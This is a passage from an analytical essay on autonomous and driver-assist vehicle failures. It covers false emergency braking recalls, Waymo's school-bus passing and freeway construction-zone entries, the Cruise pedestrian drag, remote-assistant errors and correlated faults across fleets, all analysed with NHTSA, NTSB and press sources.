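Hyundai used a recall to change the threshold at which its cars brake. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the company traced the sudden braking to camera software that it had "conservatively tuned" to detect frontal crashes. The remedy retunes the software to brake closer to the moment when drivers expect it. Hyundai began investigating in January 2025 after one owner's complaint, and its engineers reproduced the fault that June. It first proposed a milder service campaign, then chose a recall after hearing NHTSA's view. The filing doesn't estimate how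 many real emergencies the retuned cars will respond to later than before, so the safety gain is uncertain even if the complaints stop.

In the Daimler case, three versions of the company's own braking system produced false alarms at similar rates, while a system from the supplier Wabco, fitted to the same truck models, drew far fewer claims, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Wabco's system may be more accurate, or it may have a higher threshold and miss more hazards. Here too, counts of false alarms can't show which. Daimler said most of the events were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph, but 13 of the reports allege an injury and one involves a death.

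Repairs to privately owned cars also take time. In April 2024, General Motors began notifying the owners of 55,755 vehicles about unexpected emergency braking. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026) shows that two years later it had repaired 51,920 of them, leaving almost 4,000 unrepaired.

### Robotaxis that braked for someone behind them

NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise in December 2022, after three crashes in which a Cruise car with a safety driver aboard braked hard while another road user was approaching fast from behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), which covers 1,194 vehicles, lists three ways this could happen. The software could mispredict the path of the vehicle close behind, the sensors could lose precision because that vehicle was so near, or the software could respond wrongly to a supposed risk ahead that was unrelated to the vehicle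 behind.

Braking is usually the wrong response to a vehicle closing in from behind, though it is right for most hazards ahead. An attentive driver who saw a motorcycle approaching too fast would hold a steady speed or move over.

According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), Cruise's system commanded 7,632 hard-braking events, and the agency concluded that the cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of those crashes involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and resulted in an injury. NHTSA selected the braking events by how sharply the car slowed, regardless of the reason, so they include proper stops and an unknown number of false alarms.

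Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. The recall report includes no figures, so outsiders can't check whether this is true. Cruise (2024) wrote that it disagreed with the agency's conclusion and filed the recall to resolve the investigation.

Zoox had very similar crashes. In its chronology, Zoox describes two from April 2024, both involving test vehicles with a safety driver. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the Zoox car braked too hard for a bicyclist beside it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly and crossed behind a Zoox car from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the car.

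NHTSA reviewed Zoox's hard-braking data and linked four collisions to the behavior. All four involved vulnerable road users and three caused injuries, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). One did not meet the conditions for a federal crash report, so it came to light only because the agency asked for the braking data.

Zoox updated its test vehicles in July 2024 and its driverless ones that November, and reported no repeats after the San Francisco crash. It argued that the fault was too mild and too unlikely to count as a defect, but in March 2025 it recalled the software in 258 vehicles, and NHTSA closed the case. I would not call the fault mild, even with only four collisions, because a motorcyclist has much less protection in a rear impact than someone in a car.

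## How can a car follow its programmed priorities into the wrong action?

A car can also detect a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly, because its planning software prioritizes the wrong goal. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove past them. A Waymo car kept driving into floodwater it had detected, and a Cruise car pulled over to clear the road while dragging a pedestrian.

### How a planner weighs its goals

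A planner has to avoid collisions, obey traffic law, make progress toward the destination and keep out of other people's way. These goals often conflict, and engineers have two basic ways to settle the conflicts.

Developers can rank a car's goals in a fixed order, so that it never sacrifices a higher goal for a lower one. This is easy to understand, but a car that always put the law above progress would stay stuck behind a broken-down truck if it had to cross a solid line to get past. Developers can instead assign penalties, and the planner picks the path with the lowest total. They can also combine the two methods, for example by ruling out any path that leads to a collision and scoring the rest.

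In a hypothetical example, a car has stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out. The planner sets a penalty of 50 for driving on before the arm folds in. The penalty for blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus or a fire engine, is 80 multiplied by the estimated chance that the car is in the way.

| Estimated chance that the car is blocking the bus | Penalty for staying | Penalty for driving on | What the car does |
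|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 50 | Stays |
| 60% | 48 | 50 | Stays |
| 90% | 72 | 50 | Drives past the bus |

If engineers change the prediction software so that its estimate in such scenes rises from 5 to 90 percent, the car starts passing school buses, even though nobody changed the penalties. The ranking was wrong from the start, but it did no harm while the estimates stayed low.

Engineers have good reasons to set a high penalty for blocking other vehicles. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in downtown Austin, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The ambulance took another street, and officials said the delay did little harm, but a similar delay might do more harm in another emergency. A car at a red light may have to cross the stop line to let a fire engine through. The high penalty suits those cases, but it can make a car pass a stopped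 school bus when the law requires it to stay.

Ten goals make 45 pairs that could conflict, and which goal the car follows also depends on estimates from other parts of the software. Engineers can't test every combination, so they may discover a bad ranking only when a change elsewhere exposes it.

### Why Waymo's cars left stopped buses

Waymo described a similar conflict in its recall report to NHTSA. Its cars already had features that keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that was stopping for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

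But the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a school bus loading children leaves only after its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so a car that stays stopped until then doesn't delay it.

Waymo dates the first known case to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on too early. On the same day, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, steered right to clear the bus's front corner, then turned left across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. It then drove away down the other side, past the stop arm. The two accounts may describe the same event, but the car slowed in Waymo's account and stopped in NHTSA's.

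News coverage of the Atlanta bus led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. The agency reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing elsewhere. That month, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in the number of buses its cars passed and found the fault. On October 30 a company safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

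In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on November 24 whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo decided on one eight days later, on December 2. Its report lists 12 citations related to the fault, from September 25 to November 14, and no collisions.

### Buses that the recall doesn't explain

Waymo's account is the best available, because only the company can see what its software computed. It probably doesn't explain every passed bus, though.

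Koopman noted that in many of the public videos the car never visibly stopped or slowed. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for Austin's school district, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some never stopped. A car that drives straight past may not have recognized the bus's signals.

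The dates also don't fit the faulty release perfectly. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations "since May 2025". If the count begins with an incident in May, that incident happened three months before the faulty release existed. And the Austin car that passed a bus in January 2026, two months after the fix, did so because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

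Koopman suspects that a deeper cause is a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which one model learns to drive from examples instead of passing information through separate steps. This is speculation, and Waymo's description of a new prediction method neither confirms nor rules it out. If Koopman is right, nobody wrote down how the car ranks its goals, and engineers can learn the ranking only by watching the car drive.

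### The reports that continued

On November 5, Waymo assured the Austin school district that its updates would solve the problem. Fifteen days later, the district's lawyers replied with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), which listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's assurance. In one of those, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

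The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. When it announced the recall in December, Waymo said the fixes it had already made were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The district also lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test that month. Two or three more violations followed. By early March 2026, the district's police had issued 25 tickets.

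The November update appears to have helped. Six more violations occurred in about 15 weeks, a rate roughly 70 percent lower than before, allowing for school holidays. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the update removing one cause and leaving others in place.

According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), the recall query that NHTSA opened on November 6, 2026 covers the cars running Waymo's fifth-generation system, nearly three quarters of its fleet. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

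That finding is less damning than it sounds. The faulty release was on the road for about two months, and the query came almost a year after the fix, so the rate could have fallen a lot even though most incidents came later. But the finding also means that the problem extends beyond the Austin tickets, most of which came before the fix. NHTSA must be counting incidents in other cities, or ones that nobody ticketed. The agency has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't work out the rate.

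Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. But that period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but many districts have no bus cameras.

### How often people pass school buses

In a national survey during the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 school bus drivers, about a quarter of the country's total, counted 56,024 illegal passes of their stopped buses in one day. The state officials who run the survey estimate from this that people illegally pass stopped school buses more than 38 million times a year, down from 45 million two years earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'*. The figure is rough because the bus drivers count while they work, and nobody counts the vehicles that stop as they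 should.

Waymo defended itself by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its safety board considered rates of human violations before deciding on the recall. In December 2025 the company said the update had brought its cars to "a level better than human drivers", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The next month its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, called its performance around school buses "superior to human drivers", but neither statement included a rate.

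Waymo had far fewer school-bus violations in Austin than human drivers did, but Koopman estimated that its rate per car was higher. When Waymo's total stood at 19, Austin had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations to drivers of all kinds that school year, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. But Waymo had only about 200 cars in the city. Koopman divided 24 violations by those 200 cars to get 12 percent, and put the figure for human drivers at about 1 percent. Koopman's later post, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, described Waymo's record as "perhaps 10x worse".

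Koopman's calculation exaggerates the gap because a robotaxi drives much farther than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles work out to about 1,000 miles a week per robotaxi, four or five times what a typical private car covers. Per mile, Waymo's cars were still two or three times as likely as human drivers to pass a bus.

Counting encounters instead of miles could reverse the result. The survey's figures amount to about one illegal pass per bus every two days. If a bus makes 20 stops a day with its lights flashing, and three vehicles have to wait each time, there are 60 encounters a day, and human drivers pass illegally in one of every 120. Peña said that Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. If the number is 2,000, the cars would match the human rate if they illegally passed about 17 buses a week nationwide. Austin's cameras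 caught 1.5 a week at the worst time.

This comparison is no firmer than Koopman's. The 20 stops and three vehicles are guesses, Peña's encounters may include buses that weren't loading, and Austin is only one of Waymo's cities. Knowing how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus would settle the question. NHTSA requested that figure for every vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but until it is public, outsiders can't confirm whether the cars do better or worse than people.

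### Slowing down for a flood, but not stopping

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed for floodwater but kept going on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's recall covers the software of both generations of its system then in use, going back to March 2022, but the fault arises only on faster roads.

Waymo gave no cause in its filing. Stopping in a lane of fast traffic is also dangerous, so the planner may have been strongly weighted against it. A hypothetical planner might assign a penalty of 100 to driving into deep water, 30 to stopping on a 40 mph road, and 5 to stopping on a quiet street. If the software estimates a 20 percent chance that the water is deep, driving on has an expected penalty of 20. The car would then stop on the quiet street but drive into the same water on the faster road.

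Slowing down can combine the drawbacks of stopping and driving on, even though it looks like a cautious compromise. The car still enters the water, and the vehicles behind it still have to brake. A person who isn't sure how deep the water is can pull off the road, turn around, or wait to see whether other vehicles get through.

Waymo's first remedy, begun on the day of the incident, was to restrict where and when its cars drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. This shrinks the cars' operating domain but doesn't change how they respond to a flooded lane. In May, Waymo was still working on the final remedy.

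Waymo restricted its service after one flood incident with an empty car, but it wouldn't do so in Austin after 19 school bus violations around children. The Austin restriction would have disrupted its service much more. Floods are rare and local, while the school district wanted the cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours.

Koopman proposed less disruptive restrictions, such as steering the cars away from scheduled bus stops or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The second rule would leave some cars waiting behind buses with nobody getting on or off. This false alarm would be milder than braking hard on a highway, since the car has already stopped.

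### The Cruise car that pulled over

A car that stays in its lane after a crash may cause another, so Cruise programmed its cars to pull over in many cases and to stay where they were in others. Cruise told NHTSA that the choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the crash seemed.

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the next lane, where a Cruise robotaxi could not stop in time. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian, then pulled over as programmed, dragging the person 20 feet, according to Autoblog (2023).

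Cruise traced the error to the software that detects a collision and selects the response. This software could make the car pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* covers 950 systems, with software dating back two years, so the fault had probably existed long before the circumstances that exposed it occurred. After the update, the cars stay where they are in similar cases, according to Krisher (2023). California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023.

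Unlike Waymo's software at the school buses, Cruise's may have ranked its priorities reasonably, since it was already designed to keep the car still after some crashes. But it apparently misclassified this crash, and its usual response then caused the harm.

An attentive driver might also have hit a person thrown into the lane without warning. But a driver who had just hit somebody and could no longer see them would almost certainly get out and look before moving the car. Engineers can build in something similar by requiring the car to stay put after a collision until it has evidence that nobody is underneath, rather than letting it move because it hasn't detected anyone.

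### Why "violation" and "mistake" both fit badly

When a person passes a school bus, we usually want to know whether they did it on purpose, but that is hard to determine for a car.

| Case | A person's deliberate violation | A person's honest mistake | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | Sees the stop arm and passes to save time | Looks away and misses the lights | Stopped or slowed for the bus, then left to clear the way |
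| Flooded road | Sees deep water and takes the chance to get home | Takes deep water for a puddle | Detected water that might be impassable and drove on more slowly |
| Pedestrian after a crash | Knows somebody is hurt and flees | Doesn't realize that anybody is under the car | Detected a collision and pulled over |

The Waymo cars that stopped for a bus and then left did so because their software wrongly estimated that they were in the way. The violations look deliberate because the software had registered the bus and selected the illegal action, but leaving gave the cars no advantage. Fines can't change a car's behavior, either. The Austin district's tickets were paid on time, and the violations continued. "The Waymos were not learning," Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, told the Tribune.

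Pickford contrasted the cars with ticketed drivers, about 98 percent of whom didn't get a second ticket that semester. This is weak evidence that drivers learn from tickets, because if only about 1 percent of the city's drivers get a ticket at all, very few would get a second one even if they learned nothing from the first.

The idea of an honest mistake doesn't fit either. We excuse mistakes because the person lacked information or lost concentration, but the software had the information it needed about the bus and was never distracted. The closest human parallel may be a new employee who follows an instruction literally in a situation that whoever wrote it never imagined, though most employees would hesitate if they saw children in the road.

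Waymo's engineers made an honest mistake in August when they changed the prediction method without realizing what it would do at a school bus. By November, Waymo's managers knew that cars had passed buses after the assurance to the district, and they deliberately kept the cars running during bus hours. Koopman calls this gambling with children's lives. Waymo disagreed with the district about the size of the risk.

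Penalties can influence that kind of decision, but the ones in Austin were tiny. At $300 each, 25 tickets come to $7,500. A stronger Texas measure was due to take effect at the end of May 2026. It requires companies to get the state's authorization to carry passengers and to certify in writing that their cars can obey traffic law.

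## Where do human errors reappear when there is no driver?

The engineers who changed Waymo's prediction method in August 2025 made a mistake that took effect weeks later, when the company's cars encountered school buses. More generally, Cummings argued in IEEE Spectrum that automation has moved human error in crashes from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, where people write the code.

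Human errors also reappear outside the code, because people supervise, maintain and manage the machines (Macrae, 2022, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*). Uber's engineers chose the one-second pause before hard braking that was in use in the Tempe crash. Waymo's map had no hard edge around the utility pole that its car hit in a Phoenix alley. Passengers can also make mistakes that a driver would have corrected. In February 2023, a Waymo car held up traffic on a San Francisco street because somebody had not fully closed its back door.

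The argument covers where errors reappear but not how many remain. Waymo's injury crash rate is far below that of human drivers, even though people wrote all of its software. Cummings says coding errors are harder to mitigate because they are latent, staying unnoticed until circumstances expose them. Such errors are harder to find, but a company has weeks in which colleagues, simulations and track tests can catch a programmer's mistake, while nobody reviews a driver's decision to look at a phone for two seconds.

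Uber had weakened the safety checks on its self-driving tests. Macrae studied 48 reports on the Tempe crash and found that Uber could put new software on public roads without first requiring it to pass a defined set of track tests. The company had no dedicated safety manager for its testing, and employees who saw a danger could not halt the tests.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

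According to the NTSB's preliminary report, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

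Until the assistant answered, the software had done better than four other drivers, because it had stopped and had tentatively and correctly identified what was in front of it. The assistant's error removed that precaution. The driver behind may also have taken the Waymo's departure as a sign that it was safe to go.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have had a poor camera view, misread the picture or pressed the wrong key, and each would need a different remedy. The board is also investigating a pass on January 14, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and another on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

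The mistaken "no" sent the empty car past children, which was far more dangerous than the wait of perhaps half a minute that a mistaken "yes" would have caused. Waymo could have a second assistant check each "no" before the car acts on it. If each assistant wrongly answered "no" once in 1,000 times, two independent assistants would both do so once in a million. The real gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same bad picture are not independent.

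### What a remote assistant sees and decides

Most of what the public knows about this work comes from letters that seven companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts.

At Waymo, the software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous scene. A dispatch system passes the request to a free human assistant certified for that kind of question. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is clean, and others involve finding a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average. The software keeps driving in the meantime and usually settles the question itself before the assistant replies. The assistant then takes the next request from whichever car sends one, so nobody watches a particular car throughout its trip.

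Zoox's remote assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see what the car plans to do. Motional's assistants receive data from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin. When a Motional car gets stuck in a crowded pickup area, it stops and proposes a plan, which the assistant can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes in a row.

The companies differ in how much power they give these workers. The delays below come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which drew on the letters and follow-up questions.

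| Company | The most a remote worker can do | Where the workers are | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a maneuver | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited input | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
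| Waymo | Give advice; edge a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | United States | At worst 333 |

Tesla allows what SAE defines as remote driving, but only when other options have failed and the car is stopped or almost stopped. Waymo has a tool for moving cars remotely at 2 mph, but wrote in February that it had never used it outside training.

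All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The doubt is justified, but only for advice the car can't check itself. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. In Austin the lane ahead was clear, and the car had asked for help because its software was unsure what the bus's signals meant, so it had no reliable way to check the answer.

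### How many cars one person serves

Waymo declined to give Markey a ratio of assistants to vehicles, calling it confidential. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars.

The same post reports 400,000 rides a week, which sets an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or 106 seconds per ride if none of them ever paused. The cars drive about 10 miles for each ride, counting empty trips, so these people can't be driving them. But 106 seconds would be enough for ten requests of ten seconds each, and the true number could be anywhere below that.

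Every company refused to tell Markey how often its cars ask for help. Motional came closest, writing that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6 percent now. These are shares, so they don't show whether the number of interactions per mile fell.

Nobody outside the company can work out an error rate without the missing number. Suppose assistants answer 100,000 questions a week and get one in 10,000 wrong. That would be an excellent record for a person, but it would still produce ten wrong answers a week. Waymo's crash rates already include any crashes that result, because they cover its software and staff together. They don't include errors that cause no collision, such as wrongly passing a school bus.

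### What the congressional inquiries established

Waymo's safety chief told a Senate committee on February 4, 2026 that some of its assistants work in the Philippines. Twelve days later the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) asked the Transportation Department to investigate the use of foreign-based assistants. Markey's report followed on March 31, with a request that NHTSA investigate the whole industry.

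The report found that only Waymo uses overseas assistants. They make up about half of its remote workforce and hold Philippine driver's licenses. Markey's office considers this a risk and asks whether the assistant in the Austin case had a US license. That assistant was in Michigan, so distance from US roads doesn't explain the mistake. One case isn't enough to tell whether overseas assistants do better or worse than those in the US.

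The office also objects to the range of delays, citing research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. An extra tenth of a second matters much less when an assistant is only giving advice, because reading the scene and replying takes seconds. The car in Austin was also standing still. The objection applies most strongly to Tesla, which permits remote driving and did not disclose its delay.

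Miller (2026), in *Normalize talking about the human–AV partnership*, complained that people treated the testimony as a "gotcha", as if Waymo had admitted something shameful. He is right, because calling a person for help with a confusing scene is sensible. Hiding how often it happens is a better target for criticism.

The letters also show that fatigue, intoxication and distraction, which are familiar problems among drivers, are concerns in the control room. Waymo randomly tests 45 percent of its assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months, and some of its assistants work from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility asks its assistants before each shift whether they are rested and sober, keeps their phones out of reach, and gives them a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. A tired assistant probably does less harm than a tired driver, because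 the car still brakes for obstacles.

A remote human sometimes does better than software alone. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the car stopped in its lane. A remote assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. In San Francisco, Cruise's car had decided on its own to pull over while a person was underneath it.

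When remote help isn't enough, someone at the scene has to take over. At the Austin shooting in March, a police officer had to move the Waymo car. The officer took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute, while in contact with the company, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

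### Supervisors who stop watching

Unlike remote assistants, test drivers and Level 2 drivers have to watch all the time but rarely have to act, and attention fades under those conditions.

The operator in Tempe had spent 152 hours with the automation on, along a circuit that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. Macrae reports that the operator looked down for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving. In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds. Uber had no system to detect when an operator looked down.

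Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. If two operators each look away 34 percent of the time, independently, both are looking away about 12 percent of the time. A second operator might also have objected to the first one watching the television show.

The operator also took over late. The car's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. That 0.9-second reaction time is normal, so the alert would have come too late even for an attentive person. Drivers in the nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust also had little or no warning.

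Better automation can make supervision worse. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and an alert supervisor catches 95 percent of them. One error gets through every 2,000 miles. If engineers reduce the error rate to one every 1,000 miles, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half, one still gets through every 2,000 miles. These figures are invented, and real attention may not fall so far, but they show why a Level 2 car can improve for years without its crash rate falling as much. Removing the supervisor ends this problem but leaves nobody in the car to catch the system's errors.

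### Can a company correct these errors centrally?

Defenders of automation answer that a company can correct an error once for its whole fleet, while a bad driver's habits stay with that driver. Waymo's response to floodwater supports this argument. Its interim restrictions had reached every affected car by the end of the day of the first known incident, according to NHTSA (2026), and no government could change the behavior of thousands of human drivers that fast. When Waymo found that its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software, according to its NHTSA recall notice.

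In both cases, though, keeping the cars away from the problem was quick, and fixing it took longer. How well a central update works depends on how well the company understands the cause. The school bus update also reached every car, but Waymo's cars kept passing buses.

Human habits can be corrected to some extent, contrary to the other half of the reply. School Bus Fleet reports that illegal passing of school buses fell 24 percent in some New York districts, where officials credited enforcement and education. Verra Mobility, which runs stop-arm camera programs, reports a 53 percent drop across its programs, although it has an interest in the result. These changes take years and a lot of tickets, but they reach whole populations of drivers.

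Errors by remote assistants can be corrected one worker at a time or across the whole fleet. After a mistake, Waymo withdraws the assistant's certification and requires retraining, which corrects one person, much as a ticket does. Waymo could also make its cars wait until a school bus's stop arms fold in, whatever the assistant answers. No single assistant could then send a car past a loading bus, though some cars would wait longer than necessary.

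## What happens when every car in a fleet shares the same fault?

Because all the cars in a fleet run the same software, one rule can make every car wait behind a loading school bus. Any mistake in that software is also in every car. Engineers call it correlated failure when the same fault shows up in many vehicles at once because they share software, maps or support.

Cars running the same software release tend to respond to the same scene in the same way, as when two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. Fog, black ice or a badly marked junction can also catch out many human drivers on the same evening, but people differ in eyesight, experience and caution, so some slow down or turn back.

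### The same average, on very different nights

Suppose a fleet of several thousand cars makes one dangerous error a night on average. If the cars err independently, the nightly number of errors follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, unrelated events. About 37 percent of nights then have no errors, and another 37 percent have exactly one. A night with seven or more errors happens about once in 12,000 nights, or 33 years.

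Now suppose that the errors all come from one unusual situation, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones. It arises on one night in 100, and all 100 cars that encounter it make an error. The average is still one error a night.

| Errors in a night | Nights out of 12,000, independent errors | Nights out of 12,000, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,415 | 11,880 |
| 1 to 6 | 7,584 | 0 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 120 |
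| Total errors | About 12,000 | About 12,000 |

A hundred cars that go wrong together can do harm that a hundred scattered errors can't, such as blocking every route to a hospital. A regulator who looked only at the yearly average would miss this difference and rate the two fleets as equally safe. The shared fault is also harder to notice. Over 50 nights, the fleet with independent errors would make about 50 of them, while the fleet with the shared fault has a 61 percent chance of making none.

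### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

Real faults fall somewhere between these two extremes. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones came close to the second.

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past the signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did so on April 19. The company's safety committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

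On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters that "the Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo took its cars off the freeways again the next day.

Thirteen entries into closures fell on just three of 38 days. Even if the fleet normally had one entry a day, a day with seven or more would happen by chance about once in 33 years. The cars were evidently meeting similar closures and making the same mistake.

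On June 8, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It said the cars had failed to recognize the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. For Phoenix, Waymo described only a failure to recognize the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it named both causes without saying which applied to each of the seven cars. Slade's account fits the second cause, because a planner that penalizes being close to merging traffic may prefer an empty lane behind a row of cones.

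The remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began updating the cars on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25, and finished the update on June 29.

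### The entries that came back

Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times. Waymo issued an update on November 6 to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which quotes the company's recall notice.

Whether the November update failed depends on the date of those last three entries. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the date as November 9, citing the recall documents. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the entry of three cars on Route 101 near Burlingame to November 5, the day before the update. The recall documents are the better evidence because Waymo wrote them from its own vehicle records. Their date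 means the update did not stop the entries, though one night is too little to show whether it made them rarer.

That same week, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The car moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

California's DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways from November 11. A spokesperson said the cars' repeated entries into zones where people were working posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but it also stopped freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It planned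 to keep testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

The two recalls Waymo filed on November 19 show how widely one system's faults can spread. The first concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles across the fifth and sixth generations of the company's driving system. The June recall had covered only the fifth. The sixth generation has different sensors, so changing the hardware did not remove the problem. In late November Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping its vehicles off freeways in the meantime.

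The second recall concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars for that fault on November 6.

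Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 24 known freeway entries, but this is weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each entry had a 12 percent chance of causing a collision, all 24 would still pass without one about 5 percent of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because cars that enter the same closure on the same night face the same layout and perhaps the same absence of workers, so their outcomes are not independent.

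### When the traffic lights went out

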